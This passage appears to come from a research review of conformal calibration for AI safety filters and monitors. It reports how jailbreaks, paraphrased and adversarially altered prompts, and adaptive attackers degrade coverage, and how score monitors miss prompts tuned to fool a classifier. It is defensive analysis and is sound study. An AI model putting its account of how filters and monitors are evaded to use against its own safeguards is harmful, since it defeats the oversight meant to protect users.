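In a separate test, an alarm triggered a reweighting of the calibration data. As in image recognition, conformal prediction here returns a set of plausible labels: harmful, harmless or both. The coverage target was 90 per cent, and coverage before the shift was between 88 and 91.5 per cent. The ranges below run across the four classifiers:

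| New prompts | Average delay of the alarm | Coverage lost | Coverage regained by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 28–86 prompts | 51.5–72.5 points | 0.5–39 points |
| Known jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass safeguards) | 24–42 prompts | 8.5–35 points | 2–16 points |
| Requests with text added to mislead a classifier | 25–37 prompts | −2 to 44.5 points | 0–10 points |
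| Requests mixing languages | 32–94 prompts | Not tested | Not tested |
| Requests placed in long harmless texts | 25–47 prompts | Not tested | Not tested |

Reweighting substantially helped only DeBERTa, the small classifier with the gains of 39 and 16 points. It did not substantially help the other three because each prompt was described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, which let the classifier that estimated the likelihood ratios separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. As a result, every calibration case received the same minimum weight.

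Compressing the description of each prompt to 32 numbers restored coverage on the known jailbreaks, raising it from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 per cent for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this remedy on the other shifts or measure how often the sets contained both labels. A set with both labels always contains the correct one but leaves the filter undecided, so some of the regained coverage may be of little use.

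The reweighting also had no theoretical guarantee, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the shift was not a pure covariate shift. Leong acknowledges that this affects the detection results too. When harmful prompts follow harmless ones, a classifier that works well will give them different scores and trigger the alarm. The 86.8 per cent therefore measures how well the monitor detects a change in traffic, not a loss in the classifier's accuracy.

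Real changes in traffic may also be less abrupt. In a simulation, a monitor of this kind detected the shift in at least 80 per cent of runs only when about 20 per cent of the traffic had changed. When harmless traffic came from several sources, including creative writing and code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Using such traffic to set the alarm threshold lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent.

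### Attackers who adapt

Exchangeability requires that a new harmful request be no more likely to evade the filter than one from the calibration data. An attacker who sees which requests pass can violate this condition by choosing later requests that are more likely to pass. Suppose a filter passes 1 per cent of harmful requests. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, even though each attempt comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the attacker then repeats the successful request, the filter passes it every time.

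Corrections for a bounded shift do not help unless something limits the attacker. A distribution of only successful attacks can be near the maximum total variation distance from the calibration data, which makes the bound useless. Conformal Policy Control cannot help either, because it assumes that people do not change their behaviour in response to the new policy. A limit on the number of attempts or on what an attacker can alter is a security measure that the operator has to enforce separately.

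Attackers also decide how often to attack. If 1 per cent of the calibration fields are under attack, a filter that stops no attacks has a violation rate of 1 per cent and meets a limit of 2 per cent. If attackers then target 30 per cent of fields, the violation rate rises to 30 per cent. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating only on attacked fields makes the guarantee independent of how common attacks are. The guarantee still depends on future attacks resembling the recorded ones.

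In their test, an adaptive attacker chose the least detectable successful attack from several candidates, including types absent from the calibration data. With a single fixed threshold, 3.6 to 6.5 per cent of target fields were violations, above the 2 per cent limit. With the role thresholds, none were. This is encouraging, but the attacker did not use the detector's gradients to optimise prompts against it, so the test is weak evidence about more determined attackers.

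In another test, the attacks left no matching text for the detector to find. The probability that the detector scored a violated field higher than an intact one fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. With a single threshold kept from the earlier attacks, violations made up 4.8 per cent of target fields on average and 60 per cent in the worst case. Recalibrated role thresholds reduced the rate to 0.04 per cent, but they altered or blocked 84 per cent of harmless fields. Calibration can therefore keep a filter within its limit even when its detector is useless, but only by making the filter reject almost everything.

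Monitoring a filter's scores can also fail to detect attacks. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa rated them safe. A monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs, because prompts that fool the classifier get scores like those of harmless traffic. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high harm scores, and a monitor on its scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. Monitoring a second classifier may therefore help detect an attack aimed at the first, at least until the attacker adapts to both.

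### Late and missing labels

Outcomes are harder to observe here than in the corridor, because a person usually has to read a language model's answer to tell whether it was harmful. Leong notes that labels in production rarely arrive in real time, so routine evaluation may reveal a problem only after days or weeks. Meanwhile, the filter keeps using the old threshold.

User reports arrive sooner but are incomplete. If an operator uses adaptive conformal inference with a target failure rate of 1 per cent, and users report one harmful answer in five, the rule counts every unreported failure as a success. It loosens the threshold until the reported rate is about 1 per cent, when the actual rate is about 5 per cent. Users also cannot report on answers that the filter blocked, so the operator cannot tell from their reports whether the threshold is needlessly strict.

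A random audit of both passed and blocked cases avoids this bias, but harmful cases are often rare. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 19,000 calls to find the 19 harmful ones needed to limit the share of harmful calls that pass to 5 per cent. Concentrating on calls that look suspicious finds harmful ones faster, but it misses those that the classifier wrongly rates as safe.

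The filter in *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer by how closely it agrees with other answers the model gives to the same question. It uses labels only during calibration, to link this score to factual accuracy. Running the filter therefore requires no labelling, but it cannot detect if this link weakens, for example because a new model consistently repeats the same false answer.

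### What the labels measure

None of these methods limits harm directly. Each limits a loss computed from labels, and the labels measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | A failure outside that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | High-risk fields changed by untrusted text | The agent picks the wrong tool or leaves out a step |
| Salem and colleagues | Wrong answers to exam questions | Somebody acts on a correct but dangerous answer |
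| Leong (no guarantee after a shift) | Whether the prediction set contains the dataset's label | The dataset mislabels a harmful prompt |
| Pang and colleagues | Passed answers that differ too much from reference answers | The reference answer is wrong |
| Overman and Bayati | Loss according to a second model | The second model misjudges an action |

In Overman and Bayati's method, a helpful model shortlists the actions it scores within λ of its top-scoring action, and a more cautious guardian model chooses from the list. The loss is the difference between the guardian's score for the best of all actions and its score for the best one on the list. Adding actions to the list cannot increase this loss, so the monotonicity condition holds. The guarantee is valid even if the guardian's safety scores are wrong.

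Rahman and colleagues use a measure closer to harm, because a wrong account number sends money to the wrong person. But their guarantee covers a population of fields, not whole tool calls or tasks, and a task can involve many fields.

Errors in the labels can make a filter too strict or too lax. When Salem and colleagues randomly reversed 10 per cent of the calibration labels, the share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 8.5 per cent. Most answers had been right, so the reversals mainly marked right answers as wrong, which made the rule more cautious. With a safety filter, reviewers are more likely to overlook harm, which makes the filter too lax. If they miss a third of harmful calls at random, a certified rate of 2 per cent can mean an actual rate of 3 per cent. If they miss the same disguised attacks as the classifier, the recorded rate can be zero however many attacks get through.
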